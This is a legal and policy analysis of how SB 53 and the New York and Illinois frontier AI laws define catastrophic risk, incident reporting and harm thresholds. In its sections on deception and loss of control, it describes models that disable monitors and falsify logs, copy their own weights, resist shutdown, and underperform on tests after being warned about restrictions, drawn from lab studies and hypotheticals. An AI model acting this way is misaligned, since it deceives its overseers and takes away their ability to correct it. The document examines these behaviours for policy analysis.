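SB 1047's "critical harm" was an outcome, while a catastrophic risk is the chance of one, which can exist before a company releases the model. This suits a disclosure law, because a company can describe a risk before any harm occurs. SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". A court would probably ask whether a competent developer could have anticipated the harm, and whether it was likely enough to affect a sensible decision.

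The words "development, storage, use" extend the definition beyond customers' use of a model. Thieves might steal a model that a company stored badly, or the company might use it internally for months before release. A large developer's framework has to cover internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The causal test is "materially contribute", whereas SB 1047 used "caused or materially enabled". Contributing arguably requires less than enabling, since someone can contribute to a crime that would have happened anyway. If a skilled chemist already knew most of the steps for making a nerve agent and a model supplied two more, the developer could deny that the model enabled the attack, but would find it harder to deny that it materially contributed.

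The single-incident requirement excludes harm that adds up across separate events. If a model helped 60 unconnected people each kill one victim with a chemical weapon, the deaths would exceed the threshold but come from 60 incidents. Fraud is harder to classify. An AI agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts over a week might have caused one incident or thousands, because SB 53 does not define "incident."

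#### Three acts, one threshold

The three acts at the end of the definition are ways of causing a catastrophe, not three kinds of catastrophe. Each counts only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the threshold. Evading control is therefore not a catastrophic risk by itself, and neither is expert-level help with a weapon that could hurt only a few people.

In the earlier example, a model copies itself to a rented machine and engineers delete the copy an hour later. The model has evaded control, but its escape creates no foreseeable risk of 50 deaths if it can do little except write marketing text. If it could attack hospital computers from the rented machine, the risk is probably foreseeable and material, even though no one was harmed.

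The law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks in advance and to describe them even if nobody has died. Casualties matter much more for incident reports.

### What changed from SB 1047's list

The weapons clause in SB 1047 covered the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, regardless of the quality of the model's help. SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance", which it does not define. This requirement concerns the quality of the help rather than uplift, the difference the help makes. A model that gave an expert such assistance would meet it even if the expert learned nothing. The clause might not cover a hint that no expert would need, even if it got a novice past the last obstacle. SB 53's clause is wider than SB 1047's in one respect, because it also counts property damage. A radiological device that closed a port could qualify if the losses passed $1 billion.

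The treatment of cyberattacks changed more. Under SB 1047, an attack on critical infrastructure counted if a model carried it out or gave a person precise instructions for it. SB 53's cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang used a model to break into a power company and approved each step, the clause would not apply, because the gang would be supervising the model. The attack would meet another part of the definition only if the model had evaded control or given expert help with a weapon.

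Wiener had told Lofgren in 2024 that attacks on the electric grid were among the "very tangible" risks his bill addressed. His next bill left out many attacks in which a person uses a model as a tool. It still covers misuse when the person leaves the model to act alone, for instance after giving an AI agent a single instruction to attack a bank. The target also no longer matters, so a cyberattack on a chain of clothing shops could count if it did enough damage.

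For other unsupervised conduct, SB 1047 covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while SB 53 covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft. Because SB 53 omits arson, this clause might not cover a billion-dollar fire started by a model if nobody was injured and no cyberattack was involved. SB 53 also requires "no meaningful" supervision, which is harder to show than SB 1047's "limited" supervision. A developer could argue that supervision was meaningful because an employee read the model's logs every evening.

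SB 53's clause on evading control requires no crime, weapon or human wrongdoer. For example, a model that runs the valves at a chemical plant could ignore its operators' commands to stop and release gas that kills 60 people. This might be hard to compare with murder and is not obviously a cyberattack, but the model would have evaded its user's control. SB 1047 might have covered the case only if the conduct matched a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, or fell under the bill's catch-all for other grave harms, which SB 53 omits.

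### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes three sources of risk from the definition.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Under SB 1047, the information had to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person." SB 53 drops that requirement, so a technique in an archive that only specialists read may now count as public. But SB 53's exclusion is narrower in another way, because it rules out every foundation model as a source, even a small one, whereas SB 1047 ruled out only covered models.

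The exclusion's scope depends largely on the phrase "substantially similar form". A model that repeats one published protocol gives its user nothing new. But if a model combines fragments from 40 papers into one working plan, a court could decide that the plan exists nowhere else. The exclusion also covers only information that is already available, so it would not easily cover a model that diagnoses a novice's failed cell culture from a photograph.

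California law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. For example, the definition would not cover the military's lawful use of a frontier model in a cyberattack on an enemy. The exclusion does not extend to state agencies, foreign governments or unlawful federal acts.

Harm caused by a model together with other software does not count if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. It mostly reassures developers that if another company builds their model into a larger product, they won't be responsible for faults elsewhere in that product. It would not protect the developer of an AI agent that chose its own targets and attacked them with ordinary hacking tools.

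Each year from 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," which determine the companies the law covers. The state has no similar procedure for revising the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident."

### What developers must report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The law counts four kinds of event:

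- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

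The item on loss of control requires an injury, but the injury can be far below the threshold for a catastrophe. It would cover a warehouse robot that broke one worker's arm after its model stopped obeying commands, but not a model that escaped to the internet and hurt nobody.

Loss of control that injures no one can still be reportable in two cases. The first is when a model evades control and causes more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which counts as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is when the model deceives its developer, even if no harm follows. An escape that involves no injury, no deception and no damage above $1 billion is not reportable.

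SB 1047 would have treated that escape differently, because it would have covered autonomous behaviour, stolen weights and failed controls whenever they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 names loss of control more explicitly but requires developers to report fewer cases of it. It also requires less reporting of theft. If a developer's weights end up with a foreign intelligence service, the developer has no duty under SB 53 to report the loss until someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows.

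The law's faster rule for emergencies doesn't fill this gap. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But under the item on loss of control, an escape becomes a critical safety incident only once it causes injury. The 24-hour duty therefore doesn't cover an escaped model that is about to cause its first injury, unless the escape already qualifies in another way, such as through deception.

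#### Deception

The item on deception is more specific than anything in SB 1047's list of incidents, although Executive Order 14110 had included deception in its clause on evading human control. A clear example would be a model that switches off a monitoring program during routine coding work and then alters the logs to hide it. The developer would have to report this if it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. As under SB 1047, the developer makes that judgement first.

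The item covers only deception of the developer, not of customers. It also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. That exception is sensible because researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a state office would gain little from a report on every deception they induce. A developer could abuse the exception by claiming that many of its tests were designed to elicit deception. But it should not apply if a model deceives its examiners during an ordinary test of programming skill, since nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

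The state may also learn about control problems from summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of models, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. A developer might report in a summary that a model keeps finding ways around its monitors, even if no single case had to be reported as an incident. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

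### New York's bill before and after its amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, began closer to SB 1047. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes' office said the bill required safety plans against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm".

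The March 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used SB 1047's term, "critical harm". It covered CBRN weapons and crimes by a model acting with limited human intervention. It did not mention evading control, although developers would have had to report the "escape" of a model's weights.

Before passing the bill in June, the legislature narrowed the clause on autonomous conduct but added a reference to evasion. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required a developer to describe how it tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. Evasion was not itself one of the bill's two routes to a critical harm.

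According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the compromise replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law but kept several of New York's own provisions.

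The definitions in New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) match California's, so the table puts the three laws in one column.

| | New York bill, March 2025 | New York bill as passed, June 2025 | California SB 53, New York as amended, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | No change | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
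| Autonomous conduct | "Limited human intervention"; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "No meaningful human intervention"; same crimes | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision; a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evasion of control | Not mentioned, apart from the escape of weights | Developers must describe tests for it | One of the three listed acts |
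| Causal standard | "Caused or materially enabled"; harm by a person counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | "Caused or materially enabled"; harm by a person counts only under a stricter test | Foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" |
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, same test | None |

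Under the stricter test in the June text, harm done by a person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. None of these conditions applied when a model acted alone, so misuse was harder to count than autonomous harm under the bill New York's legislature had passed. The amended law applies the same causal standard to both.

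The amendment also replaced New York's list of incidents with California's four items. The June text had defined a "safety incident" broadly, much as SB 1047 did, to include the escape or theft of model weights, critical failures of controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. None of these required an injury, but each had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

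New York's version kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. It also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June text.

New York's lawmakers copied only part of California's finding about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) ends the sentence at "catastrophic risks" and omits California's mention of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The omission makes no legal difference, because the definition includes evading control, but someone who read only New York's findings would not learn that the law covers it.

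### Illinois adds auditors

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template. Illinois's governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

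The Illinois Act keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk, its exclusions and its four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe it has occurred. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. New York's March 2025 bill contained a similar requirement, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

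The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure, so the Act doesn't require a separate judgment on whether a model is dangerous. But those duties include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can't check compliance with the ban without looking at some of the evidence behind the company's claims. The Act entitles the auditor to unredacted documents for this purpose.

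Illinois can also reconsider the definition more easily than California, whose yearly review covers only which models and companies fall under the law. Illinois's emergency management agency must report by January 1, 2029, and every year after that, with any recommended updates to the whole Act. New York has a similar provision starting in 2028. Either state could therefore propose a wider definition of an incident.

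### Why the plainer words came with lighter duties

SB 53's findings mention loss of control but don't explain why the Legislature included evasion in the definition. The bill's lighter duties probably made including it easier. Adding a disputed danger to SB 1047's definition could have given the state a reason to stop a release, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses the danger and tell the truth about it.

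Other bills fit this explanation. Romney's federal bill would have let an office block a model's deployment, but limited the office to five weapons and cyber risks. New York's June text banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of that harm did not include evasion. The amendment dropped the ban and added evasion to the definition. New York was copying California, which weakens this evidence, but it made both changes at the same time.

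The expert report must have helped as well, because a legislator who wrote "evading the control" into the definition in 2025 could cite experts whom the governor had chosen. Opponents could easily have attacked the phrase a year earlier. The wording itself may have come from New York, though. The legislature there had passed a bill with the words "evade the control of its large developer or user" in June 2025, a month before Wiener's main amendments to SB 53. His drafters may have borrowed the phrase and moved it from the list of tests to the definition.

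SB 1047's catch-all could have covered a disaster that involved no weapon, cyberattack or recognisable crime. SB 53 has no catch-all. This gives companies a clearer idea of what they must assess, but its drafters had to name any other danger they wanted to include. They named evasion of control and left out, among other things, a catastrophic attack on a power grid by people who use a model and supervise it throughout.

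## What do the thresholds of deaths and dollars do?

A *harm threshold* is the number of casualties or the dollar amount of damage that an outcome must exceed to meet a bill's definition of catastrophe. SB 53 requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

The thresholds are mainly meant to limit developers' duties to extreme cases. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, that the bill's high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured".

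A number also gives courts something to check. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without defining the phrase. Emergency planners use it for any event that injures more people than local services can treat, which in a remote county could be a bus crash.

SB 53's threshold also affects employees. The law protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. Unless the company has also broken its disclosure duties, an engineer who fears that a model could help someone kill 30 people is not covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

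Insurers and emergency agencies also use casualty counts and dollar losses to describe hurricanes and industrial accidents. These measures make an AI catastrophe sound like a disaster the state already knows how to plan for, which suited sponsors who wanted to avoid talk of *The Terminator*. But the threshold has no upper limit, so the definition can include human extinction without mentioning it. A blackout that seriously injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills millions both meet the test.

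### How the figures changed

| Text | People | Money | How events add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of "damage" | A "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure counts together |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
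| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | "A single incident" |

Wiener's staff may have taken the figures of 100 people and $1 billion from New York's RAISE Act, which had the same figures when the legislature passed it in June 2025. An Illinois bill, HB 3506, also used them, and its text refers to "rights in money" as well.

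The casualty figure fell to 50 in the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published with its July analysis. The staff explained at length why they wanted audits, faster incident reports and a revenue test for large developers, but they didn't explain the new casualty figure. It appears only in the marked-up text, below a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". In a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the committee gave no reason for either 50 people or $1 billion. The change probably wasn't a concession to AI companies, because a lower casualty figure makes the law cover more.

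Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, while leaving the damage threshold at $1 billion, also changed how the two compare. One casualty used to count as much as $10 million of damage and now counts as much as $20 million. Nothing in either analysis suggests that anyone made this calculation.

SB 53's $1 billion threshold will become easier to reach as prices rise, because the definition does not adjust it for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money. The California Legislature had tied the sums in SB 1047's definition to consumer prices from 2026.

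The New York and Illinois laws that copied California's definition use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, as do another Illinois bill, SB 3261, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July. Capitol News Illinois reported the property figure in SB 315 as $1 million, which a single warehouse fire could exceed, but this is probably an error.

Researchers have also borrowed the numbers. A 2026 study from Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center examined how a major act of terrorism involving AI might happen, and counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the team had taken these thresholds from frontier AI laws. Using the same thresholds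 makes the research easier to apply to the law, but it doesn't independently support the figures, because the legislators who set them had published no reason for them.

### The words that decide what counts

The change from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "a single incident" may matter more than the cut from 100 people to 50. Under the July wording, a criminal group that used a model to rob one bank a week for a year would have carried out one scheme, and the state could have added up the losses. Under the enacted wording, the developer's lawyers could argue that these were 52 separate incidents. The September analysis mentions that the bill's author narrowed "various definitions" to meet opponents' concerns, but doesn't discuss this change.

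SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury" either. A court might borrow from California's Penal Code, which defines "serious bodily injury" for the crime of battery and includes concussion and loss of consciousness. On that reading, 51 people who fainted from a gas leak and recovered the same day would meet the threshold. A stricter court might require lasting harm. Deaths and injuries count towards the same total, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries exceed the threshold. Property damage is counted separately, so an incident that killed 50 people and destroyed $1 billion of property would fall just short of both thresholds.

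"Damage to, or loss of, property" is the hardest phrase to apply, because the largest cost of many disasters is lost business, which may not count as property. The July amendments defined property as "tangible or intangible", which would cover money in a bank account or a company's data as well as buildings. But a factory that closes for a week during a power cut loses sales it never owned, so a court could reasonably decide that it has lost income rather than property.

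A court might, however, infer that some purely financial losses count as damage to property or loss of it, because SB 53 specifically excludes a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion. Legislators would have had little need for it if "property" could never include a purely financial loss. The exclusion makes sense because a brief fall in one large company's share price can reduce its market value by more than $1 billion, even if no one has lost a building or money from a bank account.

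Short summaries of the law tend to hide this problem. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the test as "more than $1 billion in loss or damage". A reader who saw only that version would assume that lost business counts. SB 1047's final text was closer to Orrick's wording, because its threshold was $500 million in "damage" and it did not mention property at that point.

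### A blackout in numbers

Suppose that someone tells an AI agent to attack a regional power company in January and then leaves it to work alone. The agent shuts down substations and wrecks several transformers, and two million people lose power for four days. The results are as follows:

- 20 people die and 15 suffer serious injuries;
- the power company spends $400 million on repairs;
- its customers lose $200 million in burst pipes, spoiled food and ruined machinery;
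- shops and factories lose $700 million of output.

Suppose too that the developer could have foreseen all this and that its model contributed materially, so that only the threshold is in doubt.

The blackout is a critical harm under SB 1047 because the $600 million in property damage is enough by itself, whether or not the 20 deaths are "mass casualties" or lost output counts. Neither the 35 casualties nor the $600 million is enough under SB 53. The blackout would meet that bill's threshold only if lost output counts as property, which would bring the total to $1.3 billion.

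The table shows what happens if 20 more people suffer serious injuries, for instance from running generators indoors, or if the agent splits the original harm equally among three attacks on different power companies, two weeks apart.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, 35 casualties | Counts | Counts only if lost output does | Counts only if lost output does |
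| One attack, 55 casualties | Counts | Counts only if lost output does | Counts |
| Three attacks, 35 casualties in all | Counts, as a series | Counts only if lost output does and the attacks form one scheme | Doesn't count, unless a court treats the attacks as one incident and includes lost output |

In the last case, each attack costs about $433 million even with lost output included, which is less than half of SB 53's threshold. Together, the attacks harm the region as much as a single attack would.

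SB 1047 also left some cases uncertain. If property damage had been $450 million instead of $600 million, a court would have had to decide whether "damage" included lost output, or whether 20 deaths and 15 injuries counted as mass casualties.

The answer affects whether the developer has to tell the state. The agent did what its user asked, so the developer could argue that nobody had lost control of it. If the agent also deceived nobody at the company and no one stole the model, SB 53 would require a report only if a catastrophic risk had materialised and caused harm. The law's wording allows two arguments about a blackout that killed 20 people. The developer could claim that it was too small to qualify. The state could reply that the definition covers a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties, and that this risk had materialised even though the blackout hurt fewer people than it might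 have.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Single software incidents have already cost far more than $1 billion. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and wiped computers at companies around the world. The U.S. government blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

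Neither total shows how much property was damaged. NotPetya destroyed data and made computers unusable, but it also stopped work at ports and factories, and the White House figure doesn't separate these costs. The CrowdStrike outage did little lasting damage to computers, which worked again once staff removed the faulty file. Most of its cost came from cancelled flights and other lost business. If lost business doesn't count toward SB 53's threshold, the outage might not reach it, even though its total cost was more than five times that amount.

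The CrowdStrike outage was also an accident. If an AI model had written the same faulty update while engineers supervised it, SB 53's definition wouldn't cover the outage, however large the losses, because there was no cyberattack, weapon or evasion of control.

NotPetya would more easily count as a single incident, because one piece of malware did the damage in one outbreak. An AI agent could cause the same total loss by breaking into hundreds of companies separately, adapting its method to each. A court might treat these as hundreds of incidents, most of them causing losses well below $1 billion.

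Neither event is known to have killed as many people as SB 53 requires. Whether a cyberattack qualifies will therefore usually depend on the dollar figure, which is less certain than the number of deaths.

### Are the thresholds too high?

Fifty casualties is low by the standards of people who study global catastrophes. In the forecasting study on laboratory skills, experts considered an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. SB 53's casualty threshold is 2,000 times lower, and its dollar threshold is 1,000 times lower.

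The threshold can still be too high for early warning. If a model helps someone kill ten people with a nerve agent, the danger is real, and the state would want to know before a larger attack. Defenders of the threshold can answer that safety plans deal with risks in advance and that courts already handle murder and negligence. But incident reports are supposed to alert the state to problems that the plans missed.

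The Assembly committee tried to fix this in July 2025 with amendments that would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached one of the danger levels in the company's own safety protocol. The state would then have learned of a dangerous ability before anyone used it. The September version removed that requirement and limited some other reports to events that had caused harm.

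Another complaint is that nobody can forecast casualties accurately enough to use the threshold. A developer can test whether its model finds flaws in a power grid's software, but the number of deaths would also depend on things it can't test, such as how cold it is on the day of the attack, how many hospitals have working generators and how fast engineers restore the supply. The same attack might kill nobody in April and 100 people in January. In a related complaint, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the terms of SB 53's whistleblower protection "inherently subjective".

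The law deals with this by requiring only a "foreseeable and material" risk, which needs no exact count. Large developers must also describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. In practice, a company turns the number of casualties into something it can test, such as whether a model can attack a well-defended network without help. This is sensible, though two companies may set their thresholds differently. The choice between 50 and 100 people makes little difference to a safety plan, because no test of a model is precise enough to tell them apart. The figure matters mainly after a disaster, when officials can count the victims.

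The objection about repeated smaller harms is harder to answer. An AI agent could steal $1.5 billion from 300,000 bank accounts without any single theft coming close to the threshold. Supporters of the "single incident" rule could reply that, without it, the law would cover almost any successful product. If enough people use a chatbot, more than 50 of them will eventually suffer serious harm that involves it, as with cars and ladders. That is a good reason not to add up unrelated accidents, but it doesn't justify dropping "scheme, or course of conduct". That phrase would have counted the thefts together, because one agent carried them out under a single plan, and still excluded unrelated accidents.

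### A threshold that protects developers

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, on February 4, 2026. The bill would have used a similar threshold for the opposite purpose, protecting developers from liability for the largest disasters. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". The harm had to involve a CBRN weapon, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

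The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for such a harm if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified for this protection by accepting certain European Union requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill to a panel on AI and social media on February 18.

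SB 53 imposes duties on a developer once a risk is large enough, whereas SB 3444 would have protected the developer from liability once the harm was large enough. If the blackout in the example had killed or injured 100 people, a careless developer could have escaped liability under SB 3444 as long as it had met the bill's conditions. The victims could have sued it as usual if the blackout had killed or injured only 35 people and lost output didn't count toward the threshold.

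A supporter could argue that no company can pay for a disaster without limit, and that protection from lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to publish safety plans. Legislators have sometimes made similar bargains with other industries. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what U.S. reactor operators have to pay for a nuclear accident but also requires them to contribute to a fund for victims. SB 3444 had no such fund, so the people harmed in the worst cases would have had the weakest claim to compensation.

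## What do the definitions leave out about loss of control?

The bills' thresholds measure damage in deaths and dollars, but people can lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system long before anyone gets hurt. SB 53 treats a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't define control, though, and researchers use the term for several different problems.

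### What researchers mean by loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, defines loss of control narrowly. AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. This definition would exclude the earlier example of a model that copied itself to a rented machine, because engineers deleted the copy within an hour.

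*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition to plan emergency responses. It separates cases where people could regain control by making enormous sacrifices from cases where they never could. It adds that a permanent loss of control doesn't have to mean extinction, since people might live indefinitely in a world they can't change.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It ranks events by how severely they harm people and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

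In all these cases an AI system does something its operators can't stop. People could also lose control gradually by handing decisions to AI systems that never disobey. The international review calls this passive loss of control and mostly leaves it out of its chapter on the subject. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Kulveit and colleagues on how economies, cultures and states could slowly stop serving human preferences in this way. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition people can lose control without a machine gaining it. For example, a country would lose control of its food supply if it came to depend on distribution software that failed and nobody remembered how to run distribution by hand.

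Researchers also study behavior that might precede an escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking whether models can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. The international review describes laboratory tests in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied files to a new server after researchers told it the files were its own code and weights.

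Experts disagree about how much these results matter. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. In February 2026 the review concluded that models showed early signs of those abilities but not enough to cause loss of control. The models lost track of long tasks, for example, and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent servers. Part of that assessment was out of date two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

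### The words that exclude each kind

#### "Foreseeable and material"

Under SB 53, a model's evasion of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the threshold. This condition suits weapons, because a developer can ask a chemist what someone could do with specific instructions. Harm after an escape is harder to foresee, because it depends on what the model does next, and the developer has already failed to predict the model's behaviour.

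Developers foresee danger mainly by testing, but a model can score below its actual ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly detect when someone is testing them. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer that had seen only the low scores could honestly claim that it had not foreseen the harm.

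*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the final text, notes that late amendments added the requirement that a loss of control cause injury before it must be reported. The item on deception doesn't cover all the cases this excludes, because a model can ignore a shutdown command openly, without deceiving anyone.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that developers need not act on a specific risk until harm has occurred, which leaves employees to raise the alarm. This is slightly overstated, because large developers must follow their own published frameworks, which may require action much earlier. Employees' protection also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* says that companies tend to interpret such qualifications in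 ways that narrow a law. An engineer who sees a model resist shutdown would usually have to show why this could lead to a catastrophe.

#### "A single incident"

Gradual loss of control may never produce an incident. Over ten years, banks might let AI systems decide who gets a loan, hospitals might let them decide who gets a bed, and the staff who used to make those decisions might retire. Nobody could name the day when the AI systems took control, and no model would have evaded anyone's control, because people would have given it to them.

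SB 53's drafters had a good reason to leave this out. The law places duties on companies that build frontier models, and no single company could assess or prevent a change that thousands of its customers make together. Rules on lending or hospital care would deal with it more directly.

The phrase is a bigger problem when a model really is trying to escape. Such a model might spend months stealing small amounts of money and computing power before it did anything dangerous. That would be the best time to stop it, but each theft would be too small to matter under SB 53 unless the developer could foresee what the thefts would lead to.

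#### "If the conduct had been committed by a human"

SB 53 compares a model's conduct with murder, assault, extortion and theft. The comparison works when a model empties bank accounts, but it works badly for the conduct that worries researchers most, because much of that conduct is not a crime when a person does it. For example, an employee who deliberately does badly on a test, or refuses to go home when told to, has usually committed none of the four crimes.

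Copying is harder to classify. If an employee copied a company's model to a private server, a court might well call it theft, so a model that copied its own weights might meet the test. The court would still have to decide whether a company that keeps the original has lost any property, and how much the copy is worth.

The clause on evading control covers only some of what the crime test misses. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust the chlorine in its supply without asking anyone. The agent cuts the dose to meet a cost target, and 60 people die of an infection before anyone notices. A human who did this carelessly might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on SB 53's list of crimes. The company never told the agent to stop, and the agent used only the permissions it had, so the developer could argue that the agent evaded nobody's control. A lawyer for the victims could reply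 that the company never wanted unsafe water, but the clause refers to control, not to the user's wishes. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy, attribute catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but this malfunction might still fall outside the definition.

#### "More than 50 people"

SB 53's duties don't grow with the size of a risk once it exceeds the law's threshold. Developers may divide their own thresholds into several levels, but the law doesn't require them to do this or to spend more effort on worse outcomes.

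The meaning of "material" matters most when a terrible outcome is unlikely. A one-in-twenty chance of killing 100 people means five expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 8 million. A developer could still argue that the smaller probability isn't material. In securities cases, American courts judge whether an event is material by weighing its probability against its size. If a California court did the same, even a small chance of extinction would count as material.

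The threshold also doesn't account for whether people could recover. Stix and colleagues measure persistence separately from severity because two events that kill the same number of people may have very different aftermaths. A blackout that kills 60 people ends when engineers restore the power, but an AI system that kills 60 people and keeps copying itself faster than anyone can delete it could go on causing harm. Reports and fines, which under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, are based on the assumption that someone can learn from the disaster and prevent the next one.

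### Why the difference matters for safeguards

A company that prepares mainly for misuse will build the wrong protections for some kinds of loss of control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. For misalignment, where a model acts on goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended, it proposes better training and oversight, backed by security measures that would limit the harm if the training failed.

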